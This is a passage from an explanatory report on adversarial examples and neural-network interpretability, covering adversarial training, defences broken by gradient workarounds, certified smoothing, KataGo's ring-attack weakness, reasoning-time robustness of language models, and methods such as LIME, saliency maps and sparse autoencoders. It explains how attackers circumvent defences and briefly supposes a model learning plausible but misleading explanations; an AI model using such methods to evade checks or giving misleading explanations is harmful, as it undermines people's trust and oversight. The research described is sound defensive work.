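minimise over w the average of [ the maximum over δ of loss(w, x + δ, y) ]

Here w stands for the weights, x for an image, y for its correct label and δ for the attacker's change to the image. The attacker may change every brightness value, but none by more than a fixed limit, which was 8 of 255 levels for the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Training with this formula lowers the highest loss the attacker can cause by changing x, whereas ordinary training lowers the loss on x itself.

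One training step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images and shift each brightness value at random within the limit.
2. Compute how the loss changes with each value, and move every value 2 levels in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Bring back any value that is now more than 8 levels from the original.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been seven moves.
5. Keep the altered images fixed, and change the weights to lower the loss on them, using the correct labels.

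The two-pixel network from the start of this report illustrates the last step. An attack on its picture of a dog changed the pixels from 1 and 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.6, which lowered the probability of "dog" from 0.73 to 0.65. Training on the altered pixels, with a learning rate of 0.1, changes the first hidden unit's weights from 1 and −1 to about 1.06 and −0.96. The same attack is still the worst one available, but it now leaves the probability of "dog" at 0.68.

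The method depends on the attack in steps 2 to 4 finding something close to the worst change. Mądry and colleagues checked this by restarting the search 100,000 times on each of several images. The searches ended at many different altered images, but the loss was nearly the same at all of them, so a much worse change is probably hard to find by following gradients. Networks trained against an attack that took a single large step learned to handle the narrow set of images it produced, but had no resistance to a longer search. Network size also mattered, because small networks trained against the longer search gave every image the same label.

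The paper's best CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly and 45.8% of attacked ones. With ordinary training, the same design classified 95.2% of clean images correctly. The paper called the result "still far from satisfactory" but concluded that secure networks were within reach.

### Defences that only seemed to work

Other researchers looked for defences that needed less computation, such as cleaning up each image before classifying it or adding randomness to the network. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) tested nine defences that a leading conference had accepted that year. All nine papers had argued that their defence would hold against an attacker who knew the weights. Seven of the defences worked mainly by making the gradient useless to an attacker, which left the weak spots in place but made them harder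 to find.

Suppose a defence passes each picture through a clean-up program that has no usable gradient. The usual attack fails because the backward pass stops there. But a cleaned picture looks almost the same as the original, so the attacker can run the clean-up program on the forward pass and skip it on the backward pass. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but good enough. If a defence relies on randomness, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws.

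Athalye and colleagues used methods like these to defeat six of the seven defences completely and one partly. Accuracy under attack fell to zero for four, and to 5%, 9% and 55% for the others. Mądry's network, which did not depend on a hidden gradient, was still 47% accurate.

The original tests often contained warning signs. If a one-step attack does better than a many-step attack, or an attacker without the weights does better than one who has them, the attack that should be stronger is not working properly. An attacker with no limit on the change should always succeed, since replacing the whole picture is then allowed. When researchers reported that unlimited attacks sometimes failed, their test was faulty.

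Since 2020, a public leaderboard called RobustBench has made such mistakes harder to make. It tests every network with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, so researchers proposing a defence have no settings to choose. According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), AutoAttack is still the leaderboard's standard tool. A network that scores well has resisted four strong attacks, but a different attack might still succeed.

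### A guarantee from random noise

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that for some images no attack of a given size can succeed, including attacks that nobody has invented. Their method works with any classifier. It adds random noise to the image many times, classifies each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. If at least a share p of the noisy copies get that answer, no change shorter than R can alter it, where

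R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each brightness value, on a scale from 0 to 1. A share p of a bell curve lies below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above its average. If σ is 0.5 and the network gives its top answer 90% of the time, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, so R is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64.

In the proof, the noisy copies form a cloud around the original picture, and altering the picture shifts the whole cloud. If 90% of the cloud is labelled "panda", an attacker does best when the other 10% lies together on one side, behind a flat boundary 1.28 standard deviations from the centre. The attacker must then shift the centre to that boundary, a distance of 0.64, before "panda" loses its majority. Any other arrangement requires a shift at least as long.

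Distance here is the overall size of the change, measured as the square root of the summed squares, as Szegedy and colleagues also did. An attacker could reach a distance of 0.64 by changing a single value by 163 of the 255 levels, or 1,000 values by about 5 levels each. If the attacker spread the change evenly over the 150,528 values of an ordinary ImageNet picture, each value would change by less than half a level, which is too little for an image file to record.

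The table gives the results on ImageNet. "Certified accuracy" is the share of test images that the method classified correctly and for which it could rule out any shorter attack.

| Distance | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

The famous change to the panda moved each value by 0.007, which adds up to a distance of about 2.7 for a picture of that size. In 2019, the guarantee covered changes of that distance for fewer than a fifth of the test images. The network might still be hard to attack on the other images, because failing to prove that it is safe does not show that an attack exists. The computer estimates p from a sample of noisy copies, so each guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, which more sampling can reduce.

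### The record since 2017

The leaderboard scores are higher than the certified ones because they count as robust every image on which the known attacks failed. The attacker can change each pixel value by up to 8 levels for CIFAR-10 and 4 for ImageNet, so scores on the two datasets are not directly comparable.

The best network from *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) scored 47.6% on ImageNet under attack, and Swin-B, a network from another group, scored 47.4%. On CIFAR-10, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) raised the record by about three points. Later that year MeanSparse, a method that modifies a network after training, took first place on both tests. It was still first when Bunzel analysed the leaderboard in July for *VanillaBench* (2026).

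| Test | Year | Network | Clean images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2017 | Mądry and colleagues | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2024 | MeanSparse | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| ImageNet | 2022 | Swin-B | 75.1% | 47.4% |
| ImageNet | 2024 | MeanSparse | 78.8% | 62.1% |

The 2017 figure comes from a weaker attack than AutoAttack, so the real improvement on CIFAR-10 is probably a little larger than 30 points. Accuracy on unaltered images also rose. But Bunzel found no network on the leaderboard newer than 2024. Progress may have stalled, or researchers may have moved on to other problems, and the leaderboard alone doesn't show which.

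People would not score 100% on the CIFAR-10 test either. Bartoldson and colleagues had three people classify the 2,629 attacked images that their best network got wrong, and they averaged about 64%. Assuming that people would correctly classify every image the network got right, their accuracy on the whole test would be 90.5%. The attack had left 727 of the images showing either no clear object or plainly the wrong one, such as an animal of a different species. With those images removed, the estimate for people rose to 96.5% and the network's score to 79.5%.

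This estimate is rough, because all three people were on the research team and the assumption about the remaining images favours people. The attacks were also designed to fool the network. According to the paper, the figure indicates how often the right answer is still visible in the picture, and people might do worse against attacks designed to fool them. Even so, the estimate makes 90% a fairer target than 100%, and the best network is about 15 points short of that.

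### The cost in ordinary accuracy

The best ordinary networks correctly classify 99.5% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images. The most robust one correctly classifies 93.6%, so it makes nearly thirteen times as many mistakes. On ImageNet the accuracies are 91.0% and 78.8%.

Robustness doesn't explain all of that gap, because the best ordinary networks often use better designs or more data. Bunzel therefore also compared each robust network with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design. On average, the robust networks were less accurate by 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The newest robust networks lose less accuracy than the early ones did, but for a company whose system is rarely attacked, the protection might not be worth several more errors in every hundred ordinary pictures.

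Andrew Ilyas told Communications of the ACM's *Malevolent Machine Learning* that the accuracy lost in robust training is "not necessarily a bad thing". He argued that the training stops a network using patterns too faint for people to notice, so the lower score is a more realistic measure of how well it recognises things the way people do. Whether this is worth the extra errors depends on what the patterns were. A network that reads mammograms could stop using traces of a particular scanner without doing worse at other hospitals, but ignoring an early sign of cancer would harm patients.

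Robustness to one kind of change also guarantees little about robustness to others. Athalye and colleagues noted that training against attacks that limit the change to each brightness value gives only partial protection against attacks with a different kind of limit. Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen's team, whose work Communications of the ACM also described, found that adversarially trained networks could be more prone to the opposite fault, giving the same answer for completely different images. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), which compares robust ImageNet classifiers with people, makes a similar point in its title.

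### More computing and longer reasoning

Defenders of deep learning had argued that more data and better training would be enough to make networks robust. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this for CIFAR-10 by training networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million computer-generated pictures of varying quality and fitting a formula to the results. Some of the gains came from using smaller networks. Earlier record-holding networks had been too large for the amount of data, and a network with 79 million weights scored about a point higher than one with 267 million using the same training compute.

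The formula also predicts that accuracy under attack will level off at about 90%, close to the estimate for people. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best graphics chips of 2024. That is more than a hundred million times the computing behind the team's own best network, so the prediction extrapolates far beyond the data used to fit the formula. It also assumes that methods stay the same, but MeanSparse gained 1.6 points that year without any such increase in scale. The result is better evidence that scale alone would require a huge amount of computing than that 90% is a real limit.

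Deliberate manipulation of language models also remains possible. With these models, developers can spend computing power in another way, by letting the model reason for longer before it answers. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tried this at OpenAI with two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. More reasoning made most of the attacks they tested less successful, and in many cases the success rate approached zero. The team had not trained the models against those attacks, so memory of them does not explain the improvement. In some important cases, longer reasoning did not help.

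Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found the same benefit in smaller open models, but only while the written reasoning stayed hidden. When it was accessible, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) adds that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already fairly robust, for instance because it was trained on attacked data. This suggests that reasoning works better alongside adversarial training than in place of it. These studies used models from 2024 and 2025, and the effect may differ in size in current ones.

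### Does skill bring robustness?

A network that is only moderately good at its task might well be easy to fool. Researchers can use the game of Go to test whether the problem disappears when a system is far better than any person. Players take turns placing stones on a board and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, learned mostly by playing against itself. It combines a network with a search program that looks ahead through possible moves.

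In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents solely to beat KataGo. The opponents played a fixed copy of KataGo and could compute its network's output for any position, but had no access to the weights. The first successful opponent won on something close to a technicality, by getting KataGo to end the game early, when the scoring rules favoured the opponent. A hand-written rule completely stopped this attack.

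The team then trained a second opponent against the protected program. This opponent gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. It won 97% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

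The new opponent was weak enough at Go that amateurs could beat it. An expert player on the team learned the trick from its games and won more than 90% of his own games against a highly ranked KataGo program on a public server. He won even after giving the program a head start of nine stones, which would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone. People have since used the trick against several other leading Go programs.

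Search plays much the same role in Go as longer reasoning does in a language model, and it helped in a similar way. When KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, the opponent's win rate fell to 72%, but a search that large takes more than an hour per move even on a very good home computer.

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began to repair the fault by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with a ring. The original opponent soon stopped winning, but after more training it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games against the repaired version, which was examining 4,096 positions per move.

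Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested that repair after another year of training and tried two more:

- **More practice with rings.** A new opponent still won 56% of games against KataGo's version of May 2024, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.
- **Nine rounds of attack and defence.** KataGo trained against each new opponent, and the opponent then trained against the improved KataGo. The final version usually beat all the earlier opponents, but the last one won 42% of games at 65,536 positions per move. A separately trained opponent won 81% at 512 positions, using less than 5% of the computing that had gone into the defended program.
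- **A different type of network.** The team replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, the design used in language models, in case the fault lay in the convolutions. Ring attacks beat that too.

The repairs made attacks harder, particularly against a program that searches deeply, and Wang and colleagues thought that far more adversarial training might eventually make attacks impractical. But the failures fit Marcus's argument better than his opponents'. To a person, the successful rings are minor variations on one idea, and a novice can learn to defend against all of them. KataGo learned to handle the rings in its training games but lost to new ones, much as Marcus would expect of a system that had practised on examples of rings without forming the concept.

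As with images, nobody can search a person for blind spots the way these opponents searched KataGo, but that does not explain why the programs miss a trap that amateurs can easily see.

### Was Chollet right?

In 2019 the press published two very different forecasts within a few months. In May, MIT Technology Review's *How we might protect ourselves from malicious AI* suggested that adversarial examples "are not inevitable". It based this on the work of Ilyas's team, who had tried to remove the faint, easily altered patterns from a set of images and then trained a network on them. Attacks on that network succeeded 50% of the time, compared with 95% for an ordinary one. In October, *Why deep-learning AIs are so easy to fool* quoted Chollet's claim that there were no fixes for the "fundamental brittleness" of deep networks.

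The best CIFAR-10 network now withstands the standard attacks on three-quarters of the test images, up from less than half in 2017, and training on broad data has made networks such as CLIP much better at handling ordinary changes. Chollet was therefore wrong if he meant that nothing would help much. But the most robust image classifiers remain well short of the human estimate, on a test that allows only one narrow kind of change, and they make more mistakes on unaltered images. This evidence still supports him if he meant that nobody could make a network as hard to fool as a person without making it worse at its task.

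The least supported part of Chollet's claim is the word "fundamental". Seven years of incomplete repairs show that the problem is hard, but not that it is built into deep networks. Chollet's remedy was to add abilities that networks lack, such as writing their own programs. KataGo already combines its network with a conventional search program and still loses to the ring strategy. A different combination might do better, but its designers would need to test it against an opponent trained to find its mistakes, as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo.

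## In what sense is a network opaque when every number in it can be read?

Researchers found KataGo's blind spot by training an opponent to beat it, not by reading its weights, which anyone can download. Journalists call such a program a black box even though anyone can inspect all of it. They use the phrase for at least four different complaints, and a remedy for one may not address the others.

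| Complaint | Example | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| The owner keeps the model secret | COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict who will be arrested again | Publishing the model |
| The weights are open but carry no human labels | AlexNet's 60 million weights | An account of what the network's parts represent |
| Nobody can give a reason for a single decision | Vedaldi's patient, whose mammogram a network flags | Reasons that really led to the decision |
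| Nobody can predict behaviour on new inputs | Pomerleau's Humvee at the bridge | Tests or proofs that cover those inputs |

Secrecy is the easiest kind of opacity to understand. Scientific American's *Why We Need to See Inside AI's Black Box* explains that a company can hide the learning algorithm, the training data or the finished model, but that researchers may not fully understand a system even when all three are open. *How the machine thinks* separates secrecy from two other kinds of opacity, one that comes from the nature and scale of machine learning and one that comes from the audience's lack of technical training. Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* (2016) gives an example of the last kind. Dmitry Malioutov, an IBM researcher, could not explain a model to an insurance company because its staff had not studied machine learning. Training might have helped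 them, but even experts have no labels to explain AlexNet's weights.

### What would make a model transparent?

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that researchers often called models interpretable without saying what they meant. He distinguished three kinds of transparency:

- **Simulatability:** a person could work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time.
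- **Decomposability:** every input, weight and step has a meaning that someone can put into words.
- **Algorithmic transparency:** people understand the training method well enough to prove things about it, for example that it will always settle on the same solution.

The two-pixel network at the start of this report is simulatable, since a reader can check it with a pencil. The network for handwritten digits is too large for that, because someone who did one multiplication a second, without sleeping, would need almost five days to classify one digit. This problem comes from the network's size rather than its depth, and Lipton pointed out that a long enough list of rules can be harder to follow than a compact network.

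A reader can easily draw the wrong conclusion from a weight even when its label is clear. In a model that predicts flu from a weighted sum, the weight for "vaccinated" can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age and weak immunity.

None of these kinds of transparency directly gives a reason for a particular decision. Lipton treated such reasons separately, as post-hoc explanations, which are produced after the answer and can take forms such as a sentence, a highlighted picture or a list of similar cases. They may be useful without describing how the model reached the answer. Ten years later, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls interpretability ill-defined and sorts models by Lipton's three kinds of transparency.

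### Why nobody can simply label the units

Marcus observed that in an ordinary program, a programmer gives a value a name such as "last_character_typed". In a network, developers can identify a value only by its position, such as the fifth unit in the third layer. An obvious remedy is to record what makes each unit respond and label it accordingly.

Individual units in a network can sometimes be interpreted. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) cites units in an image classifier that clearly detect curves, but reports that such units are much rarer in language models. One obstacle is that a network can spread a single feature over many units. Baldi compared this to memory in Scientific American, saying that the first digit of a phone number is probably stored in a bunch of connections in the brain, not far from the other digits. The other obstacle is that one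 unit may respond to several unrelated features. Superposition, in which features share units, would produce both effects and may also make networks easier to attack.

Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it with a network small enough to draw. It had to squeeze five features into two numbers and then recover them:

h = Wx, then x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x holds the five feature values, h the two numbers in the middle, and x′ the network's reconstruction. W is a grid of weights that gives each feature a direction in the plane, Wᵀ is the same grid with its rows and columns swapped, and b holds the biases. The researchers made some features more important than others by counting errors on them more heavily.

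The network learned different representations depending on how often the features were active. When all five were always active, it kept the two most important ones, at right angles to each other, and dropped the other three. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was inactive 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

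In an ideal pentagon, with each direction of length 1, the two middle numbers would be as follows when one feature is fully active.

| Active feature | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| C | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| D | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| E | 0.31 | −0.95 |

A value of 0.31 in the first position could mean B, E or a weak A. No single label fits that position because it responds to all five features. To recover A, the network has to combine both numbers. When only A is active, Wᵀh gives 1 for A, 0.31 for its neighbours B and E, and −0.81 for C and D. A bias of −0.31 lowers the two small positive values to 0, and ReLU sets the negative ones to 0, so only A remains, at 0.69.

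Sharing causes errors when two features are active together. If A and C are both fully active, the middle numbers are 0.19 and 0.59, and the reconstruction contains only B, which is absent from the input. Sharing is useful only if this is rare. Two or more features are active in about 8% of examples when each feature is absent 90% of the time, and in 26% when each is absent 80% of the time.

The example makes a real network look easier to read than it is, because the researchers had invented the five features and knew what to look for. Nobody supplies a list of features for a real network, and a layer with hundreds of units has room for an enormous number of directions almost at right angles to one another. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what would carry over from their small networks to real ones. Researchers have since tried to find such directions in large language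 models.

### Explaining one decision at a time

The first popular remedies left the units alone and tried to explain single answers. The explanation software that Knight described is called LIME, for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It treats the classifier as a sealed box and fits a simple model to its behaviour near one input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, gave this procedure:

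1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a message or patches of similar pixels in a photograph.
2. Make thousands of copies with random parts missing (words deleted or patches turned grey).
3. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability it gives to the class in question.
4. Give each copy a weight that is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
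5. Find a weighted sum of a few parts, say ten, that best reproduces the recorded probabilities.

The last step minimises

the sum over all copies of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

where f(z) is the classifier's probability for a copy z, g(z) is the simple model's estimate, and π(z) is the copy's weight. The parts with the largest weights in the simple model are the explanation.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on an older kind of classifier, not a deep network, that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It got 94% of held-out messages right, but LIME showed that it was relying on words such as "Posting", from the message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. On web pages about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3%, not much better than guessing.

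They then removed many of the misleading words and retrained the classifier. The retrained version scored lower on held-out messages (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%), so anyone choosing by test score would have picked the worse classifier. People recruited online, with no expertise in machine learning, usually picked the better one after reading a few explanations.

This is good evidence that LIME can expose a shortcut, but the method has limits. If a classifier calls a photograph "retro" because the whole picture is sepia, no single patch explains the label. A weighted sum may also approximate the classifier poorly even close to the input, although LIME can measure how poorly. And because LIME starts from a random sample of copies, its output depends partly on chance. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the uncertainty in LIME's explanations.

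A saliency map is quicker to make. It shows how strongly each pixel affects the score for a class, measured by the gradient of that score with respect to the pixels. The fast gradient sign attack uses almost the same calculation but adds the result to the picture instead of displaying it.

In the two-pixel network, raising the first pixel's brightness raises the "dog" score at a rate of 3, and raising the second's lowers it at the same rate. For "cat" the rates are 1 and −1. If the maps show only the strength of each effect, scaled to the same maximum, the "cat" and "dog" maps are identical. They correctly show that both pixels matter, but they don't show why the network classified the image as "dog".

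### A test that some maps failed

Plain gradient maps of photographs look noisy, so researchers developed methods that produce cleaner ones. Guided Backpropagation, for example, discards negative values during the backward pass. The resulting maps often trace the outline of a bird or dog neatly enough to look convincing.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, noticed that the maps resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without a network or training. To test whether the maps depended on what a network had learned, they replaced its weights with random numbers, one layer after another from the top down, and made the maps again.

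| Method | Effect of randomising the weights |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient; GradCAM, which uses the last convolutional layer | The map changes |
| Guided Backpropagation; Guided GradCAM | The map hardly changes |
| Integrated Gradients; gradient multiplied by input | The object's outline remains, but positive and negative values no longer match the original |

They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of their training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the answer.

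If a map looks the same after the network has lost everything it learned, the map cannot explain what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues therefore concluded that the failed methods were no use for finding faults in a model. The maps in the last row of the table are a subtler problem, because their numbers changed but a person looking at them might not notice.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objected that the results depend on the pictures. Guided Backpropagation passed when the test used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. A method has little to highlight besides the object in a single-object picture, so some of the original failures may reflect the pictures as much as the method. The paper also points out that nobody normally knows what the correct map would be, so passing is weak evidence that a map is right. Researchers still use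 the test, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that maps from its new image classifier changed greatly when the weights were randomised.

### The case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that better explanations would not solve the problem. In her view, any explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model perfectly could replace it. If an explanation is right 90% of the time, a person facing a prison sentence cannot know whether their case is among the other 10%.

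An explanation can predict a model's answers well while giving the wrong reasons for them. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replied that COMPAS might use only factors that correlate with race, such as age and criminal record. If so, ProPublica's account of how COMPAS works would be wrong, though the scores could still be unfair.

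Her alternative was to use a model that people can read in the first place. Many researchers assumed that this would cost accuracy, which she called a myth. Her best-known evidence is a list of rules that a learning algorithm produced from records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts that a person will be arrested within two years in any of these cases:

- The person is male and aged 18 to 20.
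- The person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences.
- The person has more than three previous offences.

The list was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 pieces of information. In a 2018 credit-scoring contest, whose organisers had asked for black boxes with explanations, readable models did just as well. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1%, but readable results helped her team find mistakes in the data.

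Rudin also offered a reason to expect such results. When data is limited, many different models usually do almost equally well, and if there are enough of them, at least one is probably simple. She presented this as a theory, and it does not guarantee that anyone can find the simple model.

COMPAS is a poor example of a deep network's opacity. By Rudin's own account, experts designed it without machine learning, and it would probably be readable if its owner published it. The rule list therefore shows that secrecy brought no gain in accuracy, but it doesn't show that a readable model can match a deep network. The credit and grid examples are better evidence, but they use records whose entries already mean something, such as a debt or the age of a cable, while a pixel means nothing by itself.

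Rudin's group built networks that compare parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow, and add up the similarities to choose a label. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were based on. Their last step is readable, but earlier layers still compute the similarities, so a user can see that two heads matched without knowing which features made them match.

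### Asthma and pneumonia

The strongest argument for readable models comes from a mid-1990s project. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes how researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate model, but a rule-based system trained on the same kind of data learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

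Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. A model that used this pattern to decide who could go home would have put patients with asthma in danger.

The team assumed that the neural network had learned the same thing, though the paper does not describe anyone checking. They could have checked by changing "no asthma" to "asthma" in some records and seeing how the predictions changed. That would have settled the question about asthma, but their main worry was that the network had learned other dangerous patterns that nobody had thought of. They chose logistic regression, a simple weighted sum, for use with patients. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could see the weight for asthma and change it.

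Caruana later returned to the data with a more flexible readable model:

risk = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + a few terms for pairs of features

Each f is a curve that a doctor can look at and redraw. The model had 56 such terms, and in them chest pain and chronic lung disease also seemed to protect patients. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) adds heart disease to the list. These patients may also have received faster care. Caruana believes that the old neural network had also learned these patterns, and that nobody knew because the rule-based system had not learned them.

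Although the doctors could read the model's patterns, they needed their knowledge of hospitals to tell which ones were mistakes. Whether a pattern counted as a mistake also depended on what the model was for. Caruana notes that an insurer predicting its costs would want to keep the asthma pattern, because it correctly predicts who survives under normal care.

The case also does not prove that readable models involve no loss of accuracy. On the ranking measure that Zech's team used for X-rays, the new model scored 0.857 and logistic regression 0.843. The new model was about as good as the old neural network, but the network had beaten logistic regression by only about 0.02 on this set of data. On another set from the same project, the network had scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77, but Caruana and colleagues report no result for the new model there.

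Lipton had already warned that choosing transparent models to win doctors' trust could get in the way of improving health care. He also noted that simple models often need heavily processed inputs to compete with deep networks, which makes the inputs hard to interpret. Rudin's proposed rule largely avoids the first objection, because it would ban a black box from certain high-stakes decisions only where a readable model performs equally well. The rule would have little effect on language models, since nobody has a short list of rules that can write a program or summarise a contract.

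### Are people any easier to read?

Lipton's analysis partly supports Baldi's reply that people are black boxes too. People lack all three kinds of transparency, since nobody can step through a brain's calculations, label its parts or prove that its learning will succeed. They can offer post-hoc explanations, but Lipton pointed out that the process that produces a decision may be separate from the process that explains it.

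He gave the example of hiring and college admissions, where journalists and social scientists had found that praise for qualities such as "leadership" often disguised racial or gender discrimination. This shows that people can give fluent but false explanations, but not whether they believe them, so it supports Baldi less than proof that people don't know their own reasons would. It also gives developers a reason for caution, because a system trained to produce explanations that people like could learn to give plausible but misleading ones.

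The comparison with brains leaves out how people use explanations. A person who is refused a bank loan may want to dispute the decision. Lipton argued that a useful explanation in such a case must make claims that could turn out to be false and give the person a way to have the decision changed if they are. A loan officer may misreport her reasons, but an applicant can question her and appeal to her manager. A saliency map that looks the same whatever the network has learned gives the applicant no claim to dispute.

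Lipton also suggested that trust in a model need not depend on explanations. If a model makes mistakes only where people would too, handing a task over to it loses no accuracy. If it fails on cases that people find easy, someone may still need to supervise it. Networks failed in this second way when they misclassified clear photographs of dragonflies, and those failures would be just as worrying if every weight had a label explaining it.

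In some ways a network is easier to investigate than a person. Researchers can run it on the same X-ray a thousand times, changing one patch each time, or scramble one layer and compare the results, which nobody can do with a radiologist. Baldi is right that opacity alone is no reason to reject a system, but developers should still use this access to investigate how it works.

Marcus left open how much opacity would matter in the long run, but thought it could be crucial when a network is part of a larger system that engineers have to debug. American Scientist's *Escaping AI's Magic Black Box* (2025) makes a stronger claim about language models, that people cannot repair a technology they do not understand. The pneumonia project is a counterexample. Its researchers knew several ways to correct the neural network's presumed mistake about asthma, such as removing asthma from the data or retraining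 without the asthma patients. They rejected the network because they did not know what its other mistakes were.

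## How much can interpretability research now explain?

The pneumonia researchers could test their network for patterns they already suspected, but they could not search it for patterns they did not suspect. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described an attempt at such a search inside an image classifier. They studied InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, the network that mistook an altered panda for a gibbon. They went through its units one by one, worked out what each responded to, and then read the weights that connected them. They called a small group of features, together with the weights between them, a circuit.

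### Circuits in an image classifier

One early layer has a family of units that respond to curves, each at a different angle. Olah and colleagues checked this description in seven ways. They searched for images that would make one of these units respond strongly and got curves. When they rotated photographs that activated a unit, that unit's response weakened and the unit for the next angle responded instead. The weights also fit the description, since each unit takes input from simpler curve units through a 5-by-5 grid whose positive weights lie along a curve. When the researchers set the weights by hand, they got a detector that behaved much like the trained one.

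The last check is the most demanding, because it is hard to rebuild a part from scratch without knowing how it works.

A larger circuit, four layers deep, recognises dog heads. Separate pathways detect left-facing and right-facing heads and suppress each other, and later units respond to heads facing either way. The circuit mostly responds to eyes, fur and snout in sensible positions, rather than in any arrangement. That counts against Kellman's claim that such systems do not recognise things by overall shape. It does not show how much the final label depends on shape, and the experiments with elephant-skinned cats suggest that texture usually mattered more.

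The method ran into trouble with cars. One unit detects them by responding to windows above wheels, but the next layer spreads this information over several units that mainly detect dogs. Another unit responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If a unit with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them could represent any of 25 connections. Olah and colleagues had spent thousands of hours studying individual units and wrote that they had only begun to understand one network.

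### Separating the features

The main obstacle was superposition, in which features share units. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) report that their team at Anthropic tried to train networks without this sharing but gave up, because ordinary training can favour units with several meanings even when nothing forces features to share.

In one small example, a network has a single hidden unit, which is either on or off, and reads four equally common kinds of text, each followed by a different word. If the unit turns on only for the first kind, the network predicts that word perfectly and otherwise guesses among three words, so its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82. If the unit turns on for the first two kinds, the network always guesses between two words, and its loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training therefore favors the second arrangement, in which the unit is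 harder to label because it responds to two kinds of text.

The alternative is to leave the network as it is and train a second, simpler one to separate the features. This second network is a sparse autoencoder. It works on the list of numbers *x* that a layer of the language model produces for one word or word fragment:

1. **Encode.** Calculate a strength for each of many possible features: fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + cᵢ).
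2. **Decode.** Rebuild the original numbers from the features: x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …
3. **Adjust the weights** to reduce ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

Here eᵢ · x is a weighted sum of the numbers in x, and dᵢ is a vector of length 1 whose direction represents feature i. The constants cᵢ and b are biases. The first part of the loss measures how far the rebuilt numbers are from the originals. The second part penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the weight of this penalty.

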